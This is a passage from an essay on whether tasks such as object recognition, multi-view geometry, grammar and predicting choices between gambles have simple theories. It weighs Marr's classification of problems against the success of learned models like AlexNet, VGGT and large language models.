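The case against a simple theory is therefore strong for arbitrary pairings and true idioms. A printed dictionary would have supported that case just as well before computers existed, so it does not depend on learned models having beaten hand-built ones.

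## Computer vision

Sutton writes in his essay that computer vision researchers once looked for edges, generalised cylinders (simple tube-like solids that together approximate an object) or SIFT features, and that the field has since discarded all of this. But vision is a collection of tasks that don't all have the same kind of theory. Marr, who worked mainly on vision, sorted some of these tasks in 1977 and counted generalised cylinders among the successes.

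### Marr's sorting of visual problems

Marr classed shape from shading, for which Berthold Horn had found a method, as a Type 1 problem. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light, and as it tilts away, its brightness falls in proportion to the cosine of the tilt angle. If plaster has a brightness of 100 where it faces the lamp, a patch with a brightness of 50 must tilt 60° away. The patch could tilt in any direction, so its brightness alone doesn't determine the shape. But a program can often work out the whole surface by assuming that it is smooth, so that neighbouring patches tilt in similar ways.

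Another was stereo, the recovery of depth from two eyes. Near objects shift more between the two views than distant ones, so the shift reveals depth, but the hard part is matching points in one view to points in the other. Marr and Tomaso Poggio based their theory on the facts that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and that depth mostly changes smoothly. Marr conceded that such results concerned low-level vision, which some researchers held in contempt. He replied that the low-level problems were probably easier and should be studied first for that reason.

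Marr thought that separating a figure from its background was probably Type 2, and doubted that it was a single problem. A program that does it needs many facts about images, such as that an outline usually continues behind whatever covers it, or that the parts of an object tend to move together. These facts call for different techniques, and in his view researchers had to sort them out one by one, improving the program a little each time. He also wrote that all of the facts derive ultimately from the cohesion and continuity of matter. Their source may therefore be simple, but the program has to work from the image, where one physical cause can leave many kinds of trace.

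Some tasks contain both kinds of problem. Marr and Nishihara proposed representing an object's shape by something like a stick figure, with axes defined by the object rather than by the viewer's position. Marr considered this a clean theory. But a program has to separate the object from its background before it can find the stick figure in a photograph.

### Recognising objects

Before 2012, programs that recognised objects in photographs usually combined hand-made features with a learned classifier. The best-known feature was SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. A SIFT program finds small spots that stand out from their surroundings and rotates the patch around each one so that the patch's main change in brightness points in a standard direction. It then divides the patch into 16 squares and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square,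 which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. Brightening the whole photograph by 20 units does not change these numbers, because they depend only on differences between pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles all of them, so the program rescales the vector they form to a standard length.

The 2012 ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. Their programs then had to name the object in new photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet, the network entered by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, got all five guesses wrong on 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

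The runner-up had fitted its classifiers to statistics of SIFT and similar hand-designed features. Both entries therefore learned to map features to names, but only the winner learned the features too. SIFT is a compact account of which changes to a photograph don't matter. It contains nothing about what a dog or a kettle looks like, so the better performance of learned features is little evidence on whether recognising such objects has a simple theory.

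AlexNet also had some human knowledge built in. Its main layers used convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. In a greyscale photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, an 11 by 11 pixel detector needs 121 weights. A layer that connected each of 40,000 outputs to each of the 40,000 pixels would need 1.6 billion, and it would have to learn about cats in the top left corner separately from cats in the bottom right. Convolution therefore compactly encodes two assumptions about photographs, that an object may appear anywhere and that nearby pixels belong together. Sutton accepts it as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks have kept. Transformers mostly do without it. They cut the image into patches and let any patch affect any other, but they usually need more data to compensate.

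Sorting images into ImageNet's thousand categories probably has no simple theory, because people chose the categories. The list includes more than 100 breeds of dog and separate entries for "cup" and "coffee mug". Optics does not determine where cups end and mugs begin, so an exact theory of the task would have to include how English speakers use such words, just as a theory of translation would have to include a dictionary.

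But these conventions may contain little information. A choice among 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million training labels could have given AlexNet at most 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, of information about how people categorize images. Its 60 million weights take up about 240 megabytes, most of which must be something else, such as regularities in the photographs or redundancy.

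Marr had a reason to doubt that naming objects was the right problem, which was that an object has many useful descriptions. A reader who learns that a fly is buzzing irritatingly on a window and that John has picked up a newspaper infers that he means to swat the fly. That inference depends on the newspaper being a light, flexible object with some area, while someone lighting a fire needs to know that it burns. The contest rewarded only one description, the object's name. There could be a simple theory of how an object's appearance changes with light and viewpoint even if there is none for the list of names, and an exact theory does exist for viewpoint.

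### Several photographs of one scene

Suppose someone photographs a courtyard from several positions, and a program has to work out where each camera stood and where everything in the courtyard is. The simplest case has two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way. A point then appears in the same row of both photographs, and only its column changes:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between the cameras ÷ depth

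With a focal length of 500 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, a point 2 metres away shifts by 25 pixels and a point 5 metres away shifts by 10.

For cameras in any position, the rule is only slightly more complicated. As *A Light Touch Approach to Teaching Transformers Multi-view Geometry* (2022) explains, a point in the first photograph could lie at any depth along one line of sight. Seen from the second camera, that line of sight is a line across the picture, called the epipolar line, and the matching point has to be somewhere on it. In symbols:

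x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

Here x₁ and x₂ each list a point's column, its row and the number 1. The fundamental matrix, F, is a 3 by 3 table of numbers that depends only on the cameras. For the side-by-side cameras, the equation reduces to the rule that matching points lie in the same row of both photographs. Eight pairs of matching points are normally enough to calculate F, with no information about what the scene contains. This is a clear example of a Type 1 theory, and it is exact for ideal cameras and a still scene.

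COLMAP, the most popular program built on this theory, finds distinctive points in each photograph, matches them between photographs, and uses the matches to calculate the cameras' positions. It then places each point where the lines of sight from different cameras meet. The last step, bundle adjustment, slightly shifts the estimated positions of all the cameras and points until the predicted pixel positions fit the observed ones as closely as possible.

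Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, trained a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters to go directly from photographs to cameras and depths. Apart from alternating between layers that work within one photograph and layers that connect all of them, its design contains almost nothing specific to geometry. They tested it on sets of ten random images, from videos of houses (RealEstate10K) and of everyday objects (CO3Dv2). The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages the share of image pairs for which a method gets the cameras' relative rotation and direction right, over tolerances of up to 30°:

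| Method | Houses | Objects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with learned matching | 45.2 | 25.3 | about 15 seconds |
| VGGSfM, which combines learning with bundle adjustment | 78.9 | 83.4 | about 10 seconds |
| VGGT | 85.3 | 88.2 | about 0.2 seconds |
| VGGT followed by bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | about 1.8 seconds |

Ten random images are a hard test for COLMAP, which works best with many overlapping photographs. Still, VGGT leads by a large margin on the videos of houses, which none of these methods had trained on.

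In the bottom row, where the network supplies a good starting point, the old geometry still removes more than half of the remaining shortfall on houses. The theory also gave a smaller improvement on a third dataset. VGGT can predict the position of each point directly, or it can predict depths and camera parameters, from which a formula gives the positions. Using the formula reduced the average error from 0.709 to 0.677.

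The weak part of COLMAP is its matching of points between images. A blank wall has no distinctive points to match, and a façade with 20 identical windows has too many similar ones. Learned weather models also beat systems built on known physics, but those systems had trouble partly because they had to approximate clouds too small for their grid. COLMAP's equations are exact and quick to solve, and the difficulty is getting correct numbers to put into them.

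VGGT's task is also broader than the one the theory covers. The network reconstructed a plausible scene from two photographs that did not overlap, and another from an oil painting. The epipolar equation applies only to points that appear in both photographs, so for the pair without overlap the network must have relied on what scenes usually look like.

### Geometry in the training data

VGGT learned partly from datasets whose camera positions came from programs like COLMAP, just as the weather networks learned from data that a physical model had helped to produce. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a newer version. The researchers started with about 40 million videos and used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to remove half as too difficult and another 40% as likely to give inaccurate results. They matched points in the rest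 with SIFT and several learned methods, and ran COLMAP. After further checks they kept 800,000 videos, 2% of the original number. So SIFT, which Sutton considered discarded, was still being used to prepare training data for a leading vision network in 2026.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels on Sintel, an animated film whose true camera positions are known. The labels scored 96.4 on the 30° measure, while MegaSaM, a method that combines learned depth estimates with optimisation, scored 62.1. But this comparison left out 8 of the 23 sequences, as well as everything that moved. The theory gives excellent answers on the minority of videos that suit it.

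Moving objects are a particular problem because the epipolar equation assumes a still scene. If a ball looks bigger in the second photograph, either the camera or the ball may have moved. Older methods added hand-made assumptions about how things move, which Wang and colleagues consider brittle. Their largest network learned its assumptions from data. With the tolerance cut to 3°, it scored 40.0 on Sintel against MegaSaM's 22.5, and ran about 50 times faster. More data also helped steadily, as Sutton would expect. When the number of training sequences rose from about 2,000 to 2 million, the average error in point positions fell from 0.275 to 0.073.

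### Whether the networks use the geometry

A network could do all this by relying on patterns in typical scenes, or it could have learned the geometry. In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) looked for the fundamental matrix, F, inside VGGT and two similar models. For each layer, they trained a small separate network to calculate F from that layer's activations. In VGGT, this began to work well around layers 12 to 14 of 24.

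On its own, this is not surprising. Nobody had trained the models to produce F, but VGGT had learned to predict the cameras, and the cameras determine F. If a network predicts the cameras correctly, F can be recovered whatever method the network uses.

The experiments on matching are stronger evidence. Each attention layer contains several heads, which each give their own weights to the patches. In VGGT's layers 10 to 16, many heads gave the highest weight to the patch in the other photograph that showed the same point of the scene. When Bratulić and colleagues switched off only four such heads in one layer, out of 384 in the layers that connect the photographs, the predicted cameras became much less consistent with the true matches. Switching off heads in random early or late layers made no significant difference. The network therefore seems to match points first and work out the cameras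 from the matches, in the same order as COLMAP. (The heads may do other things as well, as the researchers acknowledge.)

VGGT also uses knowledge that COLMAP lacks. Bratulić and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with white patches. About half of the attention heads that had matched a covered point still picked out the right place. VGGT's estimate of the geometry got only slightly worse, while the standard eight-point calculation got much worse. In another test, they arranged identical objects in a circle, and VGGT could still use uneven lighting to tell them apart, while traditional methods struggled. With perfectly even lighting, every method failed, as the theory implies, because the photographs no longer contained the information needed.

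Some of the information passed between images can also be compressed. VGGT-Ω attaches 16 extra sets of numbers to each image. In a quarter of the layers that connect images, information can pass between them only through these sets. This restriction raised the error only from 0.071 to 0.073, but applying it to all the layers that connect images made the network considerably less accurate.

### Curve detectors

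Researchers have also tried to explain networks that recognise objects, though here they have no equation to look for. The most thorough attempt concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue that each neuron responds to curves at a particular orientation, whatever their colour or brightness, and that together they cover nearly all orientations.

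The photographs that excited one of the neurons most included many clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To test this, the researchers drew plain curves, some of which raised its response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Drawings of angles had less effect, and the effect grew as the corners became rounder. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how the neuron responded to them. The team estimated that clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. They attribute the rest to misfires and to faint curves he missed, which is plausible but not certain. The neurons are also fragile, since a barely visible change to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

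In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) explained how the network builds these neurons. Early layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve neurons combine those. Each curve neuron adds up evidence from short lines that run along the arc it detects. The detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, so understanding one is enough to understand most of the rest. The researchers then used this explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well.

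That is good evidence that the explanation is right, but it covers little of the network. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, roughly 1% of InceptionV1's several million. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them. They add that the basics were clear at a glance, so a rough account of the whole network might take much less time than a complete one.

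The ten neurons in this family leave gaps in the range of curve orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further detectors that fill them. These detectors don't correspond to single neurons and appear only when a sparse autoencoder, a second network, re-expresses the activity of a whole layer as a sum of a few simpler patterns.

Later layers are harder to describe. *Zoom In* (2020) gives the examples of a car detector that combines wheels with windows and a dog-head detector that combines eyes with a snout. A rule about curves can be rotated to give ten detectors, but no similar change turns a rule about cars into a rule about dogs. One layer after the curve neurons, Cammarata and colleagues found what looked like a curve detector with confusing behavior. It was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

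Programs now do some of this tracing automatically. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) measures how strongly neurons in a larger network, ResNet50, depend on one another, and uses this to extract a separate circuit for each concept in a photograph. In one example, a photograph gave 20 circuits. If most photographs yield some circuits that others don't, the full collection would be far too large for a person to grasp, even if each circuit were clear.

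Nanda and colleagues could replace most of the middle of their modular addition network with formulas. No one has produced a comparable account of a whole network that recognises photographs. This may be because such a network's solution is a bag of heuristics, as Marr's view of figure and ground would suggest, or because researchers have so far described it in the wrong units, as they did when they looked for curves one neuron at a time.

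## Grammar

Grammar is a better candidate for a simple theory than a dictionary, whose arbitrary pairings no theory can shorten. English speakers accept "the man hit the ball" and reject "man the the hit ball" even if both are new to them, so they must know something more general than a list of sentences. Linguists have been trying to write down that knowledge for about seventy years.

Noam Chomsky's approach, generative grammar, looks for a finite set of rules that produces all the grammatical sentences of a language and no ungrammatical ones. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, reproduces an early example, which goes roughly like this:

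- Sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase
- Noun phrase → "the" + noun
- Verb phrase → verb + noun phrase
- Noun → "man" or "ball"
- Verb → "hit" or "took"

These rules give eight sentences, including "the ball took the man". Adding a rule that a verb phrase can also be "said" followed by a sentence makes the number infinite. Chomsky distinguishes competence, the knowledge that such rules describe, from performance, which is what people actually say, with their slips and lapses of attention.

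### Marr's two views of syntax

In his 1977 essay, Marr first used Chomsky's work as a model for Type 1 theories. He wrote that a competence theory of English syntax is "precisely what I mean by a computational theory for that problem". Like the formula for the Fourier transform, it specifies what to compute but not how a brain or a program computes it.

A few pages later Marr doubted that English syntax has such a theory. The information a speaker wants to convey presumably isn't arranged in a sequence. Someone describing a dinner party knows, in no particular order, who sat where and who dislikes whom. But speech delivers one word at a time, so the speaker has to put the information in sequence, and the listener has to rebuild a rough copy of it. The rules of syntax may therefore be "wired-in conventions about useful ways of executing this tedious but vital operation", with no deep principle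 of intelligence behind them. Like Julesz's rule about textures, an abstract theory of syntax would then fit many cases, but the real explanation would be a set of separate processes.

Marr only called this "entirely possible", and his reason supports no stronger claim. Conventions can be short, like the rules for addressing an envelope. A narrow channel might even favour a tidy system, because the listener has to decode what the speaker encoded.

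### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

At a 2011 MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the trend towards models that learn from huge amounts of data (transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*). Chomsky did not deny that such models predict well. He said that someone who filmed enough swarming bees could predict their next move better than bee scientists can, but that the scientists wouldn't care because they aren't trying to predict it. Videos of the leaves outside his office window would likewise give better predictions about leaves than the physics department could. He objected to defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data", a notion he thought was new in the history of science.

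He did allow that statistics had worked when combined with known properties of language. In the 1950s he had assumed that a listener could find the boundaries between words by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. In English, this method finds syllables instead. It works much better with the added constraint that each word has a peak of stress.

The leaves are a good counterexample to the idea that a learned model's success shows its task lacks a simple theory. They obey short laws of motion, yet a statistical model might still predict their movement better than anyone applying those laws. Chomsky's account of how science works is less convincing. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* points out that bee scientists did collect observations on a large scale, including a record of how one bee divided her time over a life of 25 days, and that their main problem was having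 too few observations. A commenter there adds that Kepler found his laws in Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets.

Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which also contains his figures on usage and spelling. He wrote that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. This is a weaker claim than the inference from success, since it means that success counts in favour of the learned model but not against a simple theory.

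Norvig also argues from history against simple theories. Languages change through evolution and cultural accident, so he doubts that a small number of settings can describe them. In 1981, for example, Chomsky proposed that a single yes-or-no setting determines whether a language's speakers may drop pronouns. Spanish speakers say "Tengo hambre" (literally "have hunger"), while English speakers say "I'm hungry". But English speakers drop pronouns too, as when someone answers "Can't complain". Dictionaries also list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet Norvig found the sentence "It quaked her bowels". A grammar that sorts sentences into right and wrong must either reject this sentence or change its rules, which would probably make it accept many bad sentences. A probabilistic grammar can give the usage a low probability instead.

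The exceptions are better evidence than the history, because an accident of history can still follow a short rule, as regional accents often do.

Part of the dispute concerns models that nobody now defends. Chomsky showed in 1957 that a model which considers only the last few words cannot handle "She never, ever, ever fiddles" and "I never, ever, ever fiddle", because with enough repetitions of "ever" the subject is no longer among those words. Norvig agrees, but replies that this rules out only these "word chain" models. Chomsky's most famous example was "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, whereas the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Fernando Pereira later built a statistical model with word categories that assigned the original sentence a probability 200,000 times higher than the reversed one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You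 Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, complain that critics still treat modern language models as if they were word chains, a mistake they call the "String Statistics Strawman".

### Short rules and long grammars

Norvig's spelling test, in which adding "except after C" made "I before E" less accurate, rests on these estimates of the probability that an English word contains each sequence:

| Position | IE | EI |
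|---|---|---|
| After C | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Anywhere else | 0.0163 | 0.0041 |
| Total | 0.0177 | 0.0046 |

"I before E" by itself is right in 0.0177 ÷ (0.0177 + 0.0046) = 79.3% of cases. With "except after C", the cases it gets right are 0.0163 + 0.0005 = 0.0168, out of the same total of 0.0223, which is 75.3%. (Norvig's own table prints 0.163 where this one has 0.0163. That must be a slip, because a part can't exceed its total of 0.0177, and his calculation uses 0.0163.)

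Norvig adds that a table of all four-letter sequences could be far more accurate but would give no concise insight into spelling. His example shows that one popular rule is poor, but the best rule of similar length could still be good, and few people have looked for it.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, noted that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They suggested that people who work on language may never have theories as elegant as those of physics. In Pereira's summary, researchers should stop acting as if their goal were to write extremely elegant theories, and "embrace complexity".

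This has held up very well as advice to engineers. But the 1,700 pages set only an upper limit on how long a theory of grammar must be, and the limit is fairly low. At 500 words a page, they come to about 5 megabytes of text, whereas the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, take up hundreds of gigabytes. The comparison understates the length of a full theory, because the book is incomplete and relies on readers who already know English. Still, a 1,700-page theory would be much closer to something a person can grasp than any language model is.

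### Programming languages

Veres's counterexample uses programming languages, whose grammars can't turn out to be false because they define which programs are legal. In many of these languages, a statement can consist of "if", a condition, "then" and another statement, optionally followed by "else" and one more statement. Because a statement can contain statements, this rule covers nesting to any depth. John Backus of IBM, inspired by Chomsky's grammars, developed a notation for such rules.

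Veres then argues by reducing the opposing view to an absurdity:

1. Suppose that a network's success with a language shows that the language can be explained without a grammar of explicit rules.
2. Networks also succeed with programming languages.
3. So programming languages can be explained without such grammars, which is absurd, since grammars define them.

The supposition must therefore be wrong. This argument depends on the networks succeeding, and Veres considers it stronger than the usual criticism, which lists things that networks can't do and goes out of date when they learn to do them.

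The evidence for step 2 dates from 2021. On one set of programming problems, a model called GPT-Neo made syntax errors in only about 3% of its solutions to the easy problems and 5% of its solutions to the hardest. The best model tested passed every check on only 3.9% of the easy problems and none of the hardest. Models have since become much better at writing programs that work, but the old figures are useful because they show that the networks had nearly mastered the grammar when they could still rarely write a program that did what it should.

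Writing useful code requires understanding a request, choosing a method and knowing how thousands of existing components behave. A programming language's grammar covers none of this, and there may be no simple theory of it. Veres establishes that success at the whole task is not evidence about whether one part of it has a short description. English could be similar, with a compact grammar inside a much larger body of knowledge about words and the world.

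Programming languages differ from English, though, in that hand-built programs are still better than learned models at checking their syntax. A parser written from the grammar of Python accepts every legal program and rejects every illegal one, which no learned model can be relied on to do. The inference from success therefore doesn't apply to Python's grammar, because its first premise is false. Nobody has built such a parser for English, despite decades of work, and this failure is the main evidence that English grammar is messier, to which the success of language models adds little.

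Veres also suggests renaming language models "corpus models", because they represent the text they were trained on. *Modelling Language* (2024) answers that this text comes from people who follow the conventions of a language, and that a network generalises from it, unlike a JPEG file, which is meant to reproduce one image.

### Whether a language model is a theory

Some researchers claim more for language models than Norvig did for statistics. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that a trained model is itself a theory of language. He imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who writes one equation that covers both possibilities:

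force = a × (1 ÷ r) + (1 − a) × (1 ÷ r²)

If measurements give a value of *a* near 0, the second theory is right, so fitting a number has settled a theoretical question. In his view, fitting billions of weights is likewise a way of choosing among a vast range of possible theories, and the best one is "certainly in there", although in a form that linguists find hard to read.

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to an earlier version, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) object that classical mechanics supplied both candidates in this example, and the fitting only chose between them. They point out that no general formula of the usual kind gives the motion of three bodies under gravity, and networks have learned to predict it well, but nobody proposes to replace Newton's law with one of those networks. They also compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed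 the Earth at the centre and added circles upon circles until it fitted the data better than Copernicus's theory did at first.

The three-body problem supports the defenders of generative grammar, since it is another task where a short law exists but a network can be more useful. The networks trained on planetary orbits also showed that a good predictor doesn't have to contain the theory people want. The comparison with Ptolemy is less helpful because it assumes that generative grammar is in Copernicus's position. Piantadosi denies this, and a theory's shortness is not enough to establish it, since most short theories are wrong.

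Kodner and colleagues have better evidence in two rules of grammar that linguists have stated briefly. The first is that verbs agree with nouns according to the sentence's structure, not by counting words. This predicts that no language makes the verb agree with whichever noun comes third. The second, called Principle A, is that a word like "myself" has to refer to the closest suitable noun, where closeness depends on the structure. This explains why "I think she loves herself" is fine but "I think she loves myself" isn't. Both rules cover an enormous number of sentences. They are good candidates for parts of a Type 1 theory, though they are far from a complete grammar of English.

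Some people who care about generative linguistics doubt that it is doing well. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless but deserved, and finds partial support for it in the notion of simplicity used in Minimalism, the leading version of the theory.

### What children need to learn

The dispute also concerns the amount of data. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, according to Kodner and colleagues, and speak largely grammatically by the age of three or four. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Mathematical results on learning show that no learner can master every possible language from a feasible amount of data, so Kodner and colleagues conclude that children must start with constraints on what a grammar can be. This is a version of Chomsky's argument from the "poverty of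 the stimulus".

Piantadosi cites experiments in which models acquired most syntactic features from 10 to 100 million words, which is within the range a child hears. Kodner and colleagues distrust the tests behind such results. BLiMP, a widely used set, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and tests which of them the model assigns the higher probability. In two-thirds of its pairs on subject-verb agreement, the subject and verb are next to each other. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes". But the verb in the grammatical sentence always agrees with the first noun, so a model that followed this crude rule would get every pair right.

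That is a fair criticism of the tests, although a model that passes them may also know the real rule. Neither position settles how long a grammar is. If children learn grammar from little data, either the part they learn is small or they are born with much of the grammar. What they are born with could still be the jumble of conventions that Marr suspected.

### Sentence structure inside networks

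Researchers can look for linguists' structures in the networks. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb "are" agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is nearer. Linguists draw the sentence as a tree in which "are" is one link from "keys" and three from "cabinet", with "keys" and "to" in between.

Veres describes a study by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who found a simple transformation of a network's internal numbers that made the distances between words roughly match their distances in a syntax tree. Such a network could find the right noun for a verb by picking the closest noun. Piantadosi adds that networks whose processing is more tree-like also generalise better. Some networks, he notes, identify parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then aspects of meaning, although nobody designed them to.

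*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) takes such findings as a sign that the linguists' abstractions may be correct. If so, the success of learned models is evidence for a compact theory of part of language rather than against one. Veres is more cautious, because a network may not use the structure that researchers find in it, just as AlphaZero may not use the chess concepts found in it.

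Chomsky has claimed that language models reveal nothing about language because they learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words, and in others they moved the marker for a verb's number to a fixed distance after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, though the gap was much smaller when the marker was moved than when the words were randomly shuffled.

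Results from later studies with more languages differ on how general this is. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a small model largely separated 12 real languages from their impossible counterparts. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025), including Roni Katzir, another of Piantadosi's published critics, found that in most of their cases the model learned both equally easily.

These experiments are better evidence about how networks learn than about whether grammar is simple. The rule "Put the marker four words after the verb" is short, but no known human language uses anything like it. If people can't learn some short rules, a theory of human grammar has to explain why, and the explanation might be as untidy as Marr expected. Futrell and Mahowald warn against treating the models of 2026 as the limit of what this kind of research can show. That seems right, since most of these experiments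 used very small models.

### The long tail of skills

The best positive evidence that language has no short description comes from what happens as models grow. A language model's prediction error measures how improbable it found the words that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that this error falls smoothly, along a curve called a power law, as models get more parameters:

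error = floor + constant ÷ (number of parameters)^α

The floor is the unpredictability that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues set it to zero and got an α of about 0.08, so a tenfold increase in network size lowers the error by about 17%. The error has kept falling as networks have grown by many orders of magnitude. If a short theory explained language, one might instead expect the error to drop sharply once a network was big enough to hold the theory, and then to stay flat.

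Eric Michaud and colleagues offered an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). It rests on these assumptions:

- Predicting text requires a great many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and a network either has a given skill or lacks it.
- Networks learn the most useful skills first.
- The need for each skill falls off as a power law, so that text calls for the kth most common skill with a probability proportional to 1 ÷ k^(1 + α).
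- Each skill takes up about the same number of parameters.

A network that has learned the first n skills will fail on the rest, whose total probability is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ n^α. Since n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the error follows the observed curve. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the total error seems to fall smoothly. Michaud and colleagues showed this on an artificial task made of many small puzzles. They also sorted a real language model's predictions into groups that looked like skills, though the groups depend partly on the sorting method.

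If this is right, predicting text is close to a Type 2 problem, and the network's solution is a huge bag of heuristics. But the size of the bag depends heavily on α. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a curve that included a floor above zero and got an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. Putting both values into Michaud and colleagues' formula gives the share of predictions that still need an unlearned skill:

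| Skills learned | If α is 0.08 | If α is 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 8% |
| 1 million | 32% | 0.8% |

With the first value, even a million skills cover only two thirds of the task. With the second, a thousand skills cover 92% of it, and a list of them would fill a book that a patient person could read. Both cases may have a long tail, but only the first would rule out a fairly short account of most of the task.

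Other explanations account for the same kind of curve without a list of skills. Suppose someone approximates y = x² between 0 and 1 with straight lines. One line is off by at most 0.25, two lines by 0.0625 and ten by 0.0025. The error keeps following a power law as more lines are added, although the function can be written in three symbols. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that networks improve in a similar way, by fitting ever smaller pieces of a smooth function. In their account, α is small because language data vary in many dimensions, and a space with more dimensions takes far more small pieces to fill.

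Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart (2024) trained networks on artificial text generated from a fixed grammar. With more data, the networks could detect weaker connections between more distant words, and so recover deeper levels of the grammar. Their steady improvement came from learning one set of rules. A smooth scaling curve could therefore come from a long tail of skills, one smooth function or a grammar, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

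They also measure much more than grammar. Predicting the next word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" requires some knowledge of geography. Piantadosi, citing the experiments with 10 to 100 million words, thinks most of a large model's training goes into this kind of knowledge rather than syntax. English could then have a compact grammar even if no compact theory describes text as a whole. A better test would track errors on grammar alone, using sentences that models can't get right through shortcuts. If larger models kept learning rare constructions one at a time, with no sign of an end, that would be good evidence for Marr's suspicion about syntax.

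## Predicting human choices

Nobody has measured how close a short theory of English grammar comes to the best possible predictions. Economists and psychologists have measured this for a much smaller task, predicting how people choose between gambles. They have also used learned models to look for better theories of those choices.

In a typical problem, people choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100. Each option is a short list of payoffs and probabilities, and the task is to predict which one people will choose. Some experiments instead ask people for the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of a gamble.

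### Expected utility and prospect theory

The simplest rule multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the gamble's expected value. The coin toss has an expected value of $50, so by this rule everyone should prefer it to $40, but many people take the $40.

Expected utility theory, which goes back almost 300 years, replaces each payoff x with its utility, u(x):

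value = sum of p × u(x)

Utility usually rises more slowly as the amounts grow, because an extra $10 matters less to someone who already has $1,000. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the coin toss for $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3, so the theory predicts that people will take the sure money.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, from 1979, adds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, and that people distort probabilities:

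value = sum of w(p) × v(x)

A common formula for the distortion has two adjustable numbers, δ and γ:

w(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With values fitted to the answers of a group of Zurich students (δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525), a 5% chance counts as about 10%, and a 95% chance as only about 70%. The extra weight on small chances could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, since each involves a small chance of a large gain or loss. Both theories can be written in a few lines.

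### Measuring how complete a theory is

People give different answers to the same question, so a theory that predicts one answer per gamble can't be right about everyone. Its error is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it anyone could remove. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore proposed a measure they call completeness:

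completeness = (naive error − theory's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose the error is 0.50 for a naive rule, 0.32 for the theory and 0.30 for the best possible predictor. The theory achieves 0.18 of the possible 0.20 reduction in error, so it is 90% complete.

Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table to estimate the lowest achievable error. In the Zurich experiment, 179 students each valued the same 50 gambles. The table records the average of some of the answers to each gamble, and that average is used to predict the rest. With this many answers per gamble, no rule that uses only the payoffs and probabilities could do much better. The table doesn't explain the answers and can't predict them for a new gamble, but it gives a good estimate of how much of their variation a theory could explain.

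The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). The 2021 version puts prospect theory at 92% instead of 95%.

| Behaviour to predict | Naive rule | Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing gambles with two outcomes | Expected value | Expected utility | 11% |
| Valuing gambles with two outcomes | Expected value | Prospect theory | 95% |
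| First move in an unfamiliar game | Random guess | Cognitive hierarchy | 67%, 68% or 97%, depending on the games |
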